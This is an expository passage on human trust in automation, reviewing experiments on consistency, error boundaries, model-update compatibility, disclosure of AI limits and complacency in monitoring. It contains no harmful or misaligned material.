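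Jieun Lee's experiment with engineering students is a newer but weaker test of the role of self-confidence. Lee kept data from ten students, who each ran nine plants, for a total of 90 runs. In the 33 runs in which students rated their trust in the pump above their confidence in operating it, they used automatic mode 31% of the time and made an average of 19 manual adjustments. In the 49 runs in which their confidence was higher, they used automatic mode slightly less, 25% of the time, and made an average of 45 manual adjustments. Across all 90 runs, Lee found no detectable correlation between trust and time spent in automatic mode (r = 0.09), whereas Muir and Moray had found a strong relationship between trust and use. Making a controller steadier may therefore increase people's trust in it without increasing how much they use it.

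### Trust after successes and failures

Most pasteuriser experiments contained few failures or measured trust only after a whole run. Yang and colleagues measured it after every decision in an experiment with 75 people. Each participant first looked at 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the group.

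Wrong advice lowered trust more than right advice raised it. When participants were right both before and after the advice, right advice raised their trust by 1.2 points on average and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7. When they were wrong both times, the figures were 1.6 and 4.2. At these rates, it takes about three pieces of right advice to offset one piece of wrong advice.

The size of the change in trust also depended on the participant's own answers, not just on the quality of the aid. When a participant's first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ignored the advice. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it helped someone correct a mistake and by 1.2 when it confirmed their first answer. So two people can see an aid make the same number of errors and lose different amounts of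 trust in it.

After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was 70% reliable, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The aid's reliability did not detectably affect how much trust changed after a single success or failure. Yang and colleagues concluded that people ended up trusting the less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often, and each failure lowered trust.

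If trust were only a running total of this kind, consistency alone would not increase it. Suppose a postal company has two tools for reading addresses, both of which are right 80% of the time. One always gives the same reading for the same label, even when that reading is wrong. The other may read a label correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. If she kept only a running total, a clerk would trust both tools about equally. But if she sees the second tool give two readings of the same label, she has a reason to doubt it even before she knows which is correct. To find out whether she does, researchers would have to vary consistency while keeping accuracy fixed. Yang and colleagues varied accuracy, and the faults in the replicated pasteuriser differed in size as well as consistency, so neither experiment isolates the effect of consistency.

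In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) found that, across 164 comparisons from 30 studies, the factors researchers varied changed trust by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The average was 0.53 for automation-related factors and 0.49 for human-related ones. The difference was larger in the 63 correlations from 16 studies, which averaged 0.41 for automation-related factors and 0.16 for human-related ones, or about 17% and 3% of the variation in trust. This supports changing the automation before trying to change its users, but the category of automation-related factors is too broad to show how much of the effect comes from consistency.

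### Trust on the railway

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied signallers who had worked with the same automation for at least five years. The system, Automatic Route Setting, sets the paths of trains through part of the British rail network and decides which late trains should go first. It doesn't show signallers which route it will set next. They can switch it off, but they more often disable it on a stretch of track or set a route before it does.

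The researchers watched 21 signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time and recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and it differed a good deal even between signallers at the same desk under similar conditions.

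Signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system. The eight who intervened least, compared with others at the same workstations, trusted it more than the five who intervened most. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and that it gave them explicit information about what it was going to do. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it very unpredictable. But the two groups did not differ significantly on whether it was very consistent, or on whether it always made the same decision in the same circumstances.

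A signaller who doesn't know the automation's rules may be surprised by what it does, however consistently it applies them. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. It is reasonable to think that understanding and feedback matter, but the comparison with reliability is doubtful. All the signallers used the same automation, so its actual reliability and consistency varied little between them and could hardly explain why some trusted it more than others.

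The study is also small, and it compared 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour (monitoring, intervening and quiet time). About three of these 57 tests would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. Nine reached it, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the results, but it could explain some. The researchers also measured how well signallers felt they understood the system rather than how well they could predict its next route.

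### What to hold constant

A designer should first make sure that the system responds the same way to cases that users regard as alike. In the postal example, the company could photograph the same parcels several times, in different light and at different angles, and count how often the tool's reading changes. The clerks should help decide which cases count as alike. The software may process two labels very differently even though they look the same to a clerk, who will see this as inconsistent even if the software is following a fixed rule.

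Designers should pay particular attention to displays, because in the replications a varying display error reduced trust in the pump as a whole. They should not accept a constant error just because it reduces trust less. If they can't remove the error, they should tell users its size and direction so that users can allow for it. Users may not discover it themselves, because steady performance can lead people to check less.

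A button or command should have the same effect each time, unless the system has clearly entered a different mode. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty may have behaved consistently within each mode, but the officers needed to know which mode it was in.

Regular timing lets people tell a slow system from one that isn't going to act. If a route-setting system normally sets a route two minutes before a train arrives, a signaller who sees no route at one minute knows something is wrong. If the interval varies between thirty seconds and five minutes, she has to choose between waiting and setting the route herself. Sensible signallers will often set it themselves, and the designer may then mistake a timing problem for a lack of trust in the system's decisions.

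### How to notice that users are compensating

People who work with an inconsistent system often find workarounds, which can hide the problem from the system's designer. A plant's output may look normal because an operator is correcting a pump all day. A designer who knows what to look for can find these corrections in the logs. An operator who has learned a constant error corrects for it in advance, so her requests will all differ from the output she wants by about the same percentage. She can't do this with a varying error, so she will make a series of small adjustments after the pump responds. Similarly, a clerk who photographs the same label until two readings agree is probably compensating for inconsistency.

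Simple totals are less useful guides to trust. In Jieun Lee's experiments, the number of manual pump adjustments did not differ detectably between types of fault. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation more when they trusted it less, as did John Lee, but Balfe and colleagues found no significant differences in trust between railway signallers who spent a lot of time monitoring and those who spent little.

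A designer may learn more from how people monitor the automation. During a pilot study, Balfe and colleagues noticed that signallers who were waiting for the right moment to intervene sat up and watched one spot on the screen with a hand on the trackerball. At other times they leaned back and watched more casually. If signallers often sit up like this before routine decisions, the designer should ask what they expect to go wrong.

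She can then replay the case without the intervention. If the automation would have set the same route at a suitable time, the signaller was probably guarding against behaviour he couldn't predict, and more consistent timing or advance notice of the route might help. If it would have set a worse route, he was right to intervene. The signallers in the study all agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Taking over during disruption may therefore reflect well-calibrated trust, and making the system more consistent would not remove the need to intervene.

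## Making errors foreseeable to the user

The railway signallers who took over during disruption had a rough idea of when their automation would do badly. Users need this knowledge to step in at the right moments, and a system's accuracy doesn't show whether they can acquire it. Suppose a postal company is choosing between two address readers, each of which gets 90 labels right out of 100. The first misreads only the ten handwritten labels, while the second's errors follow no pattern. A clerk with time to type ten addresses can type the handwritten ones for the first reader, and all 100 parcels will have the right address. With the second reader, she can only pick ten labels at random. On average these will include one of the ten errors, so about 91 parcels will have the right address.

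The clerk should therefore trust the first reader on every printed label and on no handwritten one. She has no reason to trust the second reader more on one label than on another, so whether to check its readings depends only on cost. She should check every label if a misdirected parcel costs more than ten checks, and none if it costs less.

### The error boundary

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that a person and an AI system often perform best together when each knows how and when to complement the other. This requires the person to know when the AI errs.

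Researchers call a person's internal picture of how a system behaves a mental model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a simple definition of a mental model of reliability:

m: x → {T, F}

Here x is a case, and m gives T (true) if the user trusts the AI to get that case right and F (false) if she doesn't. A perfect m would match the error boundary, but users have to build theirs from a limited number of cases, with limited memory and attention. This definition is cruder than Lee and See's because it reduces trust to a yes or no, but a test of actual predictability can measure m directly.

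Bansal and colleagues studied two properties of the boundary and one of the task:

- **Parsimony** is how simple the boundary is. "It fails on handwritten labels" is a simple boundary, and "it fails on handwritten labels from abroad unless the ink is black" is a more complicated one.
- **Stochasticity** is how randomly the errors fall. A reader that misreads every handwritten label has a deterministic boundary. One that misreads six handwritten labels out of ten, and the occasional printed one, has a stochastic boundary.
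- **Dimensionality** is the number of features that describe each case, and so the number of places where a user might look for a pattern.

People find it easier to learn where a system errs when the boundary between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong is simple and deterministic. Experiments have shown that these properties affect people's mental models of the system and how well the person and the AI perform together.

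The clerk has more possible error rules to consider when labels have more features or the rules combine them. If each label has three yes-or-no features, such as whether it is handwritten, foreign or damaged, there are 6 possible rules that use one feature and 12 that use two. With ten features, there are 20 and 180. If the error boundary is deterministic, the clerk can discard rules quickly, because one correctly read handwritten label disproves "it fails on all handwritten labels". If the errors are partly random, one counterexample is only weak evidence against a rule, and she may need dozens of cases to tell a real pattern from a coincidence.

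A less accurate system can therefore be the better choice. Suppose that, out of 100 parcel labels, one reader gets 88 right and fails on 12 that a clerk can easily recognise, while another gets 92 right and fails without a pattern. If the clerk can type 12 addresses, she ends up with 100 correct parcels using the first reader and about 93 using the second. If nobody will check anything, the second is better. A company needs to know how much human attention will be available before it chooses a reader.

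Real error boundaries are rarely this neat, and evidence about them is still limited. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update moves the boundary

A user who has learned a system's error boundary has learned it for one version. If the developer releases a more accurate version that fails on different cases, she will trust it in the wrong places until she learns the new boundary. The compatibility score measures how far a new version preserves the old one's successes:

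compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version of an address reader reads 90 out of 100 labels correctly. The new version reads 91 correctly, but it misreads 8 that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
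| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but the new version is right on only 82 of the 90 cases that the old version got right, a compatibility of about 0.91. The other eight are errors on labels that users had learned to trust.

A clerk who knew exactly which addresses the old version misread would have accepted the 90 good readings and typed the other ten herself, getting all 100 parcels right. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she will accept the eight new errors, and her total will fall to 92. She will also still type ten addresses, nine of which the software now reads correctly. A colleague who accepts every reading, without trying to calibrate her trust, goes from 90 to 91, so the update helps her slightly while harming the clerk whose trust was well calibrated.

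In this example, a compatibility of 0.91 is close to the worst possible, because it would still be 0.90 if all nine of the new version's errors fell on labels that the old version got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, compatibility would on average equal the new version's accuracy, which is 0.91. The clerk's old knowledge is now almost useless, because the new version is right on 91% of the labels she used to trust and 90% of those she didn't. So a developer should compare the compatibility score with the new version's accuracy. If the two are about equal, users will have to relearn the boundary from the beginning.

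The score leaves out how serious each new error is and whether the errors have anything in common, both of which matter to users. It counts an error that delays a postcard the same as one that loses a passport. If all eight new errors involve labels with the postcode on the first line, the company can warn its clerks in one sentence, but it can't give them a useful warning if the errors are scattered.

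*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* treats keeping updates compatible with users' expectations as a problem for developers. One solution is to train the new version with a heavier penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. This can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't have to. An update that corrected one of the ten old errors and introduced none would also be 91% accurate. Its compatibility would be 1, and the clerk would still get 100 parcels right by keeping her habits.

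If a developer can't avoid moving the boundary, it should treat the update as a new system. It can announce the change, show users examples of the new errors and ask them to check more cases for a while. Without this help, users are likely to carry over their expectations of the old version, as people did in the experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe.

AI assistants make the problem harder because a developer can replace the underlying model without changing anything on the screen. A lawyer who has learned that her assistant summarises contracts well but miscounts their clauses may get no sign that either has changed. Her firm could keep a set of its own questions with known answers, run them on the old and new versions, and calculate compatibility separately for each type of task. It should ask each question several times, because an assistant's answers may vary between attempts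 and the firm could mistake that variation for an effect of the update.

Even then, the score would describe only the software. It would measure how much an update could damage users' knowledge, but the actual damage may be smaller because many users never learned the old boundary. To measure the actual damage, a researcher would have to ask people before and after a real update which questions an assistant will get right, then score their predictions.

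### Telling users about limits beforehand

Developers can tell users how often a system fails, why it fails or which cases it fails on, so that users don't have to discover every limit through experience. These kinds of information do not work equally well.

The simplest disclosure is a single accuracy figure. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more detailed information in an experiment with 272 people in the United States. Participants used facts such as a person's age, education and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they made 40 judgements for a possible bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group worked alone, while the others saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

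People working without AI got 78.0% of their answers right. Those who saw only the AI's predictions got 79.0%, and those who also knew beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate got 79.6%. Neither improvement was significant. Compared with seeing only the predictions, knowing the accuracy figure raised the odds that people would follow the AI by about 31%, but it gave them no way to tell which predictions to doubt.

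A fourth group saw, with each prediction, how accurate the AI was for similar people. This group got 81.5% right, significantly more than people working alone. Another group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, a form of live display, and got 82.5%. Behzad and colleagues think that accuracy for similar people may help users calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence does, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

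The researchers produced these figures by training a second model, a decision tree, on the first model's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, each with its own accuracy figure. Separating the first model's correct predictions from its mistakes proved harder than making the predictions, and the tree did so correctly only 66% of the time.

That matters because participants believed the figures. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors in the main task so that the figure was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only predictions, those who also saw accuracy for similar cases had about 45% lower odds of following the AI in the first four cases and about 88% higher odds in the other four. When the AI was right, their odds of following it were more than twice as high. The disclosure could help or harm people depending on whether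 the figure suited the case they were judging. The researchers chose the even split between helpful and misleading figures, so the net effect in a real product could be better or worse. A developer should test its disclosures on new cases just as it tests its predictions.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes a similar approach, in which developers test how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases and describe the results to users. An example of such a description is "The AI reads 98% of printed labels correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones." These descriptions are most useful when users can see which subgroup a case belongs to, as a clerk can with handwriting.

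Telling people why a system fails can lead them to trust it too much. In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues studied people who used an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing the aid make errors, participants distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason raised their trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted. People may treat the reason as an excuse. For example, a clerk who learns that a label reader sometimes fails because of glare may forgive its mistakes without checking the next label for glare.

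In a 2019 study of automated driving, Kraus and colleagues also found that an explanation protected trust. Their second experiment put 47 people in a driving simulator. Before the drive, about half learned that large, reflective white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop safely at the side of the road. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. During the drive, the car malfunctioned for some people in both groups.

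Among the 11 people who had not had the fault explained beforehand, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale after the malfunction, then recovered to 5.55 after the next stretch of driving. Among the 12 who had, trust went from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. The explanation did not detectably lower trust at the start of the drive. Developers who keep quiet about a fault for fear of putting users off may therefore be worrying too much.

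These groups are very small, and the informed drivers had both an explanation and a practice malfunction, so the experiment alone can't show which made the difference. In the researchers' first experiment, everyone experienced a malfunction in practice without learning the reason, and trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 among those who had another during the drive. This suggests that the explanation mattered more than the practice, although the comparison is between different experiments.

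However, trust that stays steady after an error is not necessarily calibrated. A driver who already expects white trucks to confuse the car learns little when one does, so she has no reason to trust it less. But a driver who trusted the car blindly would also report steady trust. A better test of whether the warning had made the error foreseeable would be whether informed drivers watched the road more closely when a white truck appeared, which the researchers did not measure.

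The largest of these experiments had the least encouraging result. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to evaluate an AI's predictions about whether skin lesions were melanomas. Each person saw 15 cases, each with scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the AI. Before starting, people saw one of five introductions: no examples, only confident predictions, only unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

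The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance, using several measures of performance. The introduction that showed the limitation changed people's ratings of individual cases compared with the introduction without examples, and it affected their calibration in about half of the comparisons. It had no detectable effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for differences such as people's propensity to trust AI. They found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

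One reason for the weak effect may be that people could do little with the warning that small changes to a photograph can alter a prediction. They saw only one version of each lesion, so they could not tell which of the 15 predictions would have changed. A driver warned about white trucks, by contrast, can see when one is ahead.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases a person saw mattered far more than the introduction. The five sets explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of people's trust ratings, and the introductions added about 3%. The researchers suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. This is doubtful, because the study measured calibration by comparing each rating with the AI's performance, which differed between sets. If every participant had given every prediction 70 out of 100 without looking at it, the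 sets would still have explained much of the variation in calibration. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which are a better guide to whether participants noticed a difference.

A warning is therefore most likely to help if it names something users can see before they act. For example, "check any label with handwriting on it" is more likely to help than "performance may vary." A company can easily test a draft warning by giving it to a few users with 20 cases and asking them to mark the ones where the system is likely to fail.

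### How the kind of error matters

People also judge a system by which cases it gets wrong. In two experiments that Madhavan and colleagues published in 2006, participants looked for targets with an automated aid. Some had an aid that missed targets people could easily see, and others had one that erred only on difficult cases. Those whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult cases, and performed worse overall.

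Users understandably lose trust in a machine that fails at an easy task, because a person who can't do easy sums probably can't do hard ones. But different tasks can be difficult for machines and for people. An address-reading machine may misread a clearly printed label because the envelope is shiny, yet read faded handwriting better than a clerk. Users are also best able to catch errors on easy cases, so these errors may damage trust the most while having little effect on the results. Errors on difficult cases can pass unnoticed. A designer who can't remove the errors on easy cases should tell users what causes them and show that they are a poor guide to performance on difficult cases.

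The source of an error might matter too. People may forgive a forecast that fails because the weather is unpredictable more readily than one that fails because the software miscalculated. Short (2026) examined this in a master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, which reports two experiments with students (202 and 161 after exclusions). The students read snowfall forecasts and decided whether a school should close the next day. Closing was correct if at least six inches of snow fell.

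Each student saw 20 forecasts, ten from each of two fictional services. Following the forecasts led to the correct decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. One of the two services also showed its raw data, with icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm and the wind. In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had been unpredictable. In the second, the raw data agreed with the snow that later fell, as if the service had miscalculated. So only students in the second experiment could, in principle, foresee an error.

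| Effect of showing raw data | First experiment (data matched the forecast) | Second experiment (data matched the snowfall) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | Higher | Higher |
| Trust at the end | No detectable effect | Higher, mainly at 70% reliability |
| Following the forecast | No detectable effect | Lower |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No detectable effect |

In the first experiment, the raw data made students trust each forecast more and decide less accurately, although it contained nothing that could reveal an error. In the second, students who saw the raw data went against the forecast more often but got no more decisions right, so they must have rejected good forecasts as well as bad ones. Most students in both experiments preferred the service that showed its data. Although the two services were equally accurate, 55% of students in the first experiment and 63% in the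 second thought the one that showed its data was more accurate.

The second experiment is not good evidence that foreseeable errors are useless, because the raw data was very hard to read. In Short's design, two signs of heavy snow meant four to six inches, and three meant six to eight. Two signs could therefore mean four inches, when the school should stay open, or six inches, when it should close. Nobody told the students this rule, and several of them reported being confused.

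The experiments also don't show much about whether people forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more than errors caused by bad software. Students who saw no raw data couldn't tell the two kinds of error apart, because both experiments looked the same to them. Short found no significant difference between the experiments in how often students followed the forecasts (p = 0.33) or decided correctly (p = 0.07). Trust at the end was lower in the second experiment (p = 0.04), but each experiment used a separate group of students, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

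Reliability had a clearer effect. Students with the more reliable forecasts followed them more often and made more correct decisions. Those with 70% reliable forecasts estimated the error rate at about 32% in both experiments, close to the actual 30%. They still followed the forecasts about 85% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second, which Short regards as too often for forecasts with that reliability. That criticism holds only if the students could tell which forecasts were wrong. Otherwise, rejecting some at random would have lowered their scores, as it did User B's.

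The students did seem to sense where the errors were. They trusted the forecast more, followed it more often and decided more accurately when it was further from six inches. Short's list of trials suggests they were right to trust it more there. Of the 40 forecasts listed across the four services, eight pointed to the wrong decision, and all eight were among the 28 forecasts between four and seven inches.

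But this knowledge could not improve their decisions much. For students with 70% reliable forecasts, 6 of the 14 forecasts between four and seven inches were misleading and 8 were not, so a student with no other information would still have done better to follow them all. The students could only open or close the school, whereas a real head teacher who sees a forecast of five inches can also wait for the morning update or ring someone who lives nearer the storm.

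## When steady reliability makes people stop checking

A head teacher can check a storm forecast by ringing someone nearer the storm, and she will probably do this less after a winter of accurate forecasts. Checking less is sensible if the forecasts have improved, but otherwise it may be complacency. The main evidence that steady reliability causes complacency comes from a flight simulation in the early 1990s, where people caught far more of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed the same.

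### The flight-simulation experiment

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once on one screen. The participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep an aircraft's two main tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges for malfunctions. The gauges' pointers normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale, and a pointer that began to fluctuate around another value meant a malfunction.

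Participants did the first two tasks by hand, while an automated system monitored the gauges. When the system detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the system missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the computer reset the gauge.

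Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments. For some participants, the monitor's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 in every block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks in four half-hour sessions, and the researchers switched the monitor off for the last two blocks to simulate a complete failure. They had warned participants that the monitor was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed and to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks.

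In the first block, the constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in how often they caught malfunctions that the monitor missed. The alternating group did better in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the monitor stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

The number of failures doesn't explain this. The 87.5% monitor missed two malfunctions in each block and the 56.25% monitor missed seven, yet the researchers found no significant difference between the people using them. The comparison is weak, however, because an even split would have put only six people at each level. The alternating group did no worse at tracking or fuel management, and it responded no more slowly to the malfunctions it caught.

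Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people in total. When people had three tasks, they were again substantially worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability was constant rather than varying, after about 20 minutes of using it. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The three-task experiment is so similar in design to the 1992 one that the two publications probably share participants, so the two results are best treated as one finding rather than as a finding and its replication.

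### Later tests

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) is a collection of US Navy research. One paper in it reports that people in the 1993 study caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges by hand, but only about 32% of the failures of steady automation. The same paper compares 8 experienced pilots with 12 nonpilots. The pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% of those that the automation missed, so experience seems to have reduced the drop in detection without eliminating it.

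In a later experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots in a similar simulation, with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. Steady, highly reliable automation increased complacency. This supports the general finding but conflicts with the 1992 report, in which the level of reliability made no detectable difference when it was constant. The newer result is more credible on that point because its sample was larger.

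The comparison with pilots and the experiment by Singh and colleagues both used automation with steady reliability. They show that people miss its failures, but they did not test the more surprising claim that people monitor better when reliability varies. The evidence for that claim still comes mainly from the original research group's small samples.

### Why people might stop looking

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the 1992 result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that a person forms on first meeting a device and that each similar encounter reinforces. Langer thought routine, repetition and very high or low workload encouraged it. On this account, people whose monitor had constant reliability made up their minds about it early and stopped looking for evidence, while people whose monitor varied in reliability kept seeing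 behaviour that didn't fit their first impression.

This explains why the two groups began alike and then diverged. It explains less well why people stopped checking a monitor that always missed seven of 16 malfunctions. If they had recognized at first that it needed constant supervision, and kept that impression, they should have stayed vigilant. They must have formed a mistaken impression or stopped checking for some other reason. Asking participants after each block how many malfunctions they thought the monitor had missed would help to separate these possibilities.

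The feedback may have given participants reason to think failures were rarer than they were. A pointer returned to the centre when a participant responded correctly, but a malfunction that nobody noticed simply disappeared after ten seconds. Someone who seldom looked at the gauges would therefore have seen few failures.

The rival account is that people stop checking because their attention is divided. Someone who is steering, pumping fuel and watching gauges can't attend fully to all three, and the task a machine already does is the obvious one to neglect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, gives attention a central role in complacency. The best evidence for this account is that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Participants may also have neglected the gauges partly because they were told to focus on the other two tasks.

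A shortage of attention can't be the whole explanation, though. People had the same three tasks when they monitored by hand, yet they caught more than twice the share of malfunctions. The alternating group also caught more failures without doing detectably worse on the other tasks, so the constant group probably had some attention to spare. People may look away from the gauges because their workload is heavy, then see no reason to check them again because the automation has been steady.

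### When checking less is rational

A person who misses failures hasn't necessarily checked too little, because checking takes time that she could spend on something else. A check is worth making when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the automation has failed, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a misdirected parcel costs a postal company 50 units and checking a reading costs 1. If the address reader fails on 1% of labels, a check saves 0.5 units on average, which is less than it costs. If the reader fails on 5%, a check saves 2.5 units and is worth making. The break-even point is 2%. A clerk who never checks a reader that fails on 1% of labels will miss every one of its errors, and she will be right not to check. (This assumes that a check always reveals an error. If she would overlook half of them, the break-even point rises to 4%.)

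Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used this kind of reasoning to question the evidence for complacency. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a cost to the way people divide their attention in the flight simulation. In the model, the best way to sample the gauges doesn't depend on the automation's reliability.

A simplified version of the gauge task shows how this can happen, even though frequent failures would seem to justify more checking. A malfunction that the automation misses stays visible for ten seconds, so someone who glances at the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times a block, can catch them all. With two missed malfunctions per block, each glance has about a 3% chance of finding one. With seven, the chance is about 12%. If catching a malfunction is worth the effort of 50 glances, a glance is worthwhile when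 its chance of finding one is above 2%. Both figures are above that, so the best policy in both cases is to glance every ten seconds.

When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. Growing carelessness would indeed be expected to make monitoring worse, but someone whose checking is improving may still be checking too little, so the trend doesn't rule out complacency.

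The 1992 experiment itself provides better evidence of complacency. The monitor missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block for the alternating group and seven for the group with constant 56.25% reliability. If frequent checking was worthwhile for the alternating group, it was even more worthwhile for the constant group, yet the constant group caught a smaller share of the missed malfunctions. The two groups can't both have been checking the right amount. Since the alternating group's vigilance had no detectable downside, the constant group probably checked too little.

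One could reply that a changing monitor gives people an extra reason to look, because each glance helps show whether the monitor is in a good or a bad period. That might justify more checking by the alternating group, but it doesn't justify so little by people whose monitor was always bad. A better reply is that the researchers measured detections, not glances, and never told participants how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a lapse in tracking. The researchers may also have missed any harm that vigilance did to the other tasks, since in another experiment in the same report, scores on the fuel task varied so much between people that an apparent benefit of automation was not significant.

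In a cleaner test, the experimenter would tell participants the losses and costs, record every glance, and compare the total with the number the failure rate justifies. The experimenter could then raise the failure rate or the loss and announce the change. If a clerk learns that her label reader now fails on 5% of labels and still checks none of them, she is complacent. If nobody has told her, she is still checking too little, but the company should give her the new figure before asking her to be more careful.

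Checking a system that rarely fails can still be rational when the possible loss is large. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable for 3½ years, or about 30,700 hours, before a failure that cost about $7 million. If we crudely assume one such failure in that time, each hourly comparison of the GPS with the Loran-C receiver would have been worth about $230. If the failure were ten times rarer, each comparison would still have been worth about $23. These figures leave out the danger to everyone on board. Comparing two positions takes a minute or two, so by any reasonable estimate the officers were complacent in not doing it.

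### Remedies for too little checking

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to return the task to the operator for a while. One experiment in Morrison's collection tested this with 18 non-pilots. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, people in a second group did so only if their own earlier detection had been poor, and a control group left the automation on throughout. All three groups caught about 35% of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. In the block right after the manual period, the first two groups caught about 60% and the control group about 30%.

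The advantage shrank over the remaining blocks. In a further experiment, a second manual period three blocks after the first helped sustain the improvement. Pilots also benefited from manual periods, although they started from a higher level. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published the comparison of the two methods in a journal article, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), which also reported that both improved detection.

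However, manual periods can reduce the number of malfunctions caught when the automation is better at the task than the operator. Suppose the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions in a ten-minute block, and the operator catches 30% of the rest. Together they catch 14.6. An operator who catches 75% by hand catches only 12, so a manual block loses 2.6. If she then catches 60% of the automation's failures instead of 30%, she gains 0.6 per block. Making up the loss would take more than four blocks at the full benefit, and the benefit fades. If the automation catches only 9 of 16, manual control is slightly better even during the manual block (12 against 11.1).

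For good automation, a designer could move the practice to a simulator, or keep the automation running in the background to correct whatever the operator misses. The second option would need its own test, because people might relax if they knew about the backup.

Manual periods can also be too frequent. In another of the Navy studies, participants switched between automatic and manual tracking 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. According to the preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose. Switching hurt performance less when participants controlled it themselves.

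The evidence for exposing people to failures in training is less direct. Singh and colleagues gave participants either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation and still found that steady, high reliability increased complacency, but that comparison tested the length of training, not exposure to failures. In the 1992 experiment, people with the 56.25% monitor encountered 70 malfunctions that it missed before the shutdown and did not become good at catching them, so exposure alone is evidently not enough. A trainer should stop after each missed failure and show the trainee what she overlooked, which the simulation never did.

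*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a critical commentary, goes further and rejects training and willpower as cures for lapses of attention. It cites evidence that attention declines rapidly whatever a person's expertise or motivation, and recommends designing systems around this limit. This is a good reason not to rely on telling operators to concentrate, but a weaker argument against practice, since ten minutes of manual work temporarily improved monitoring afterwards.

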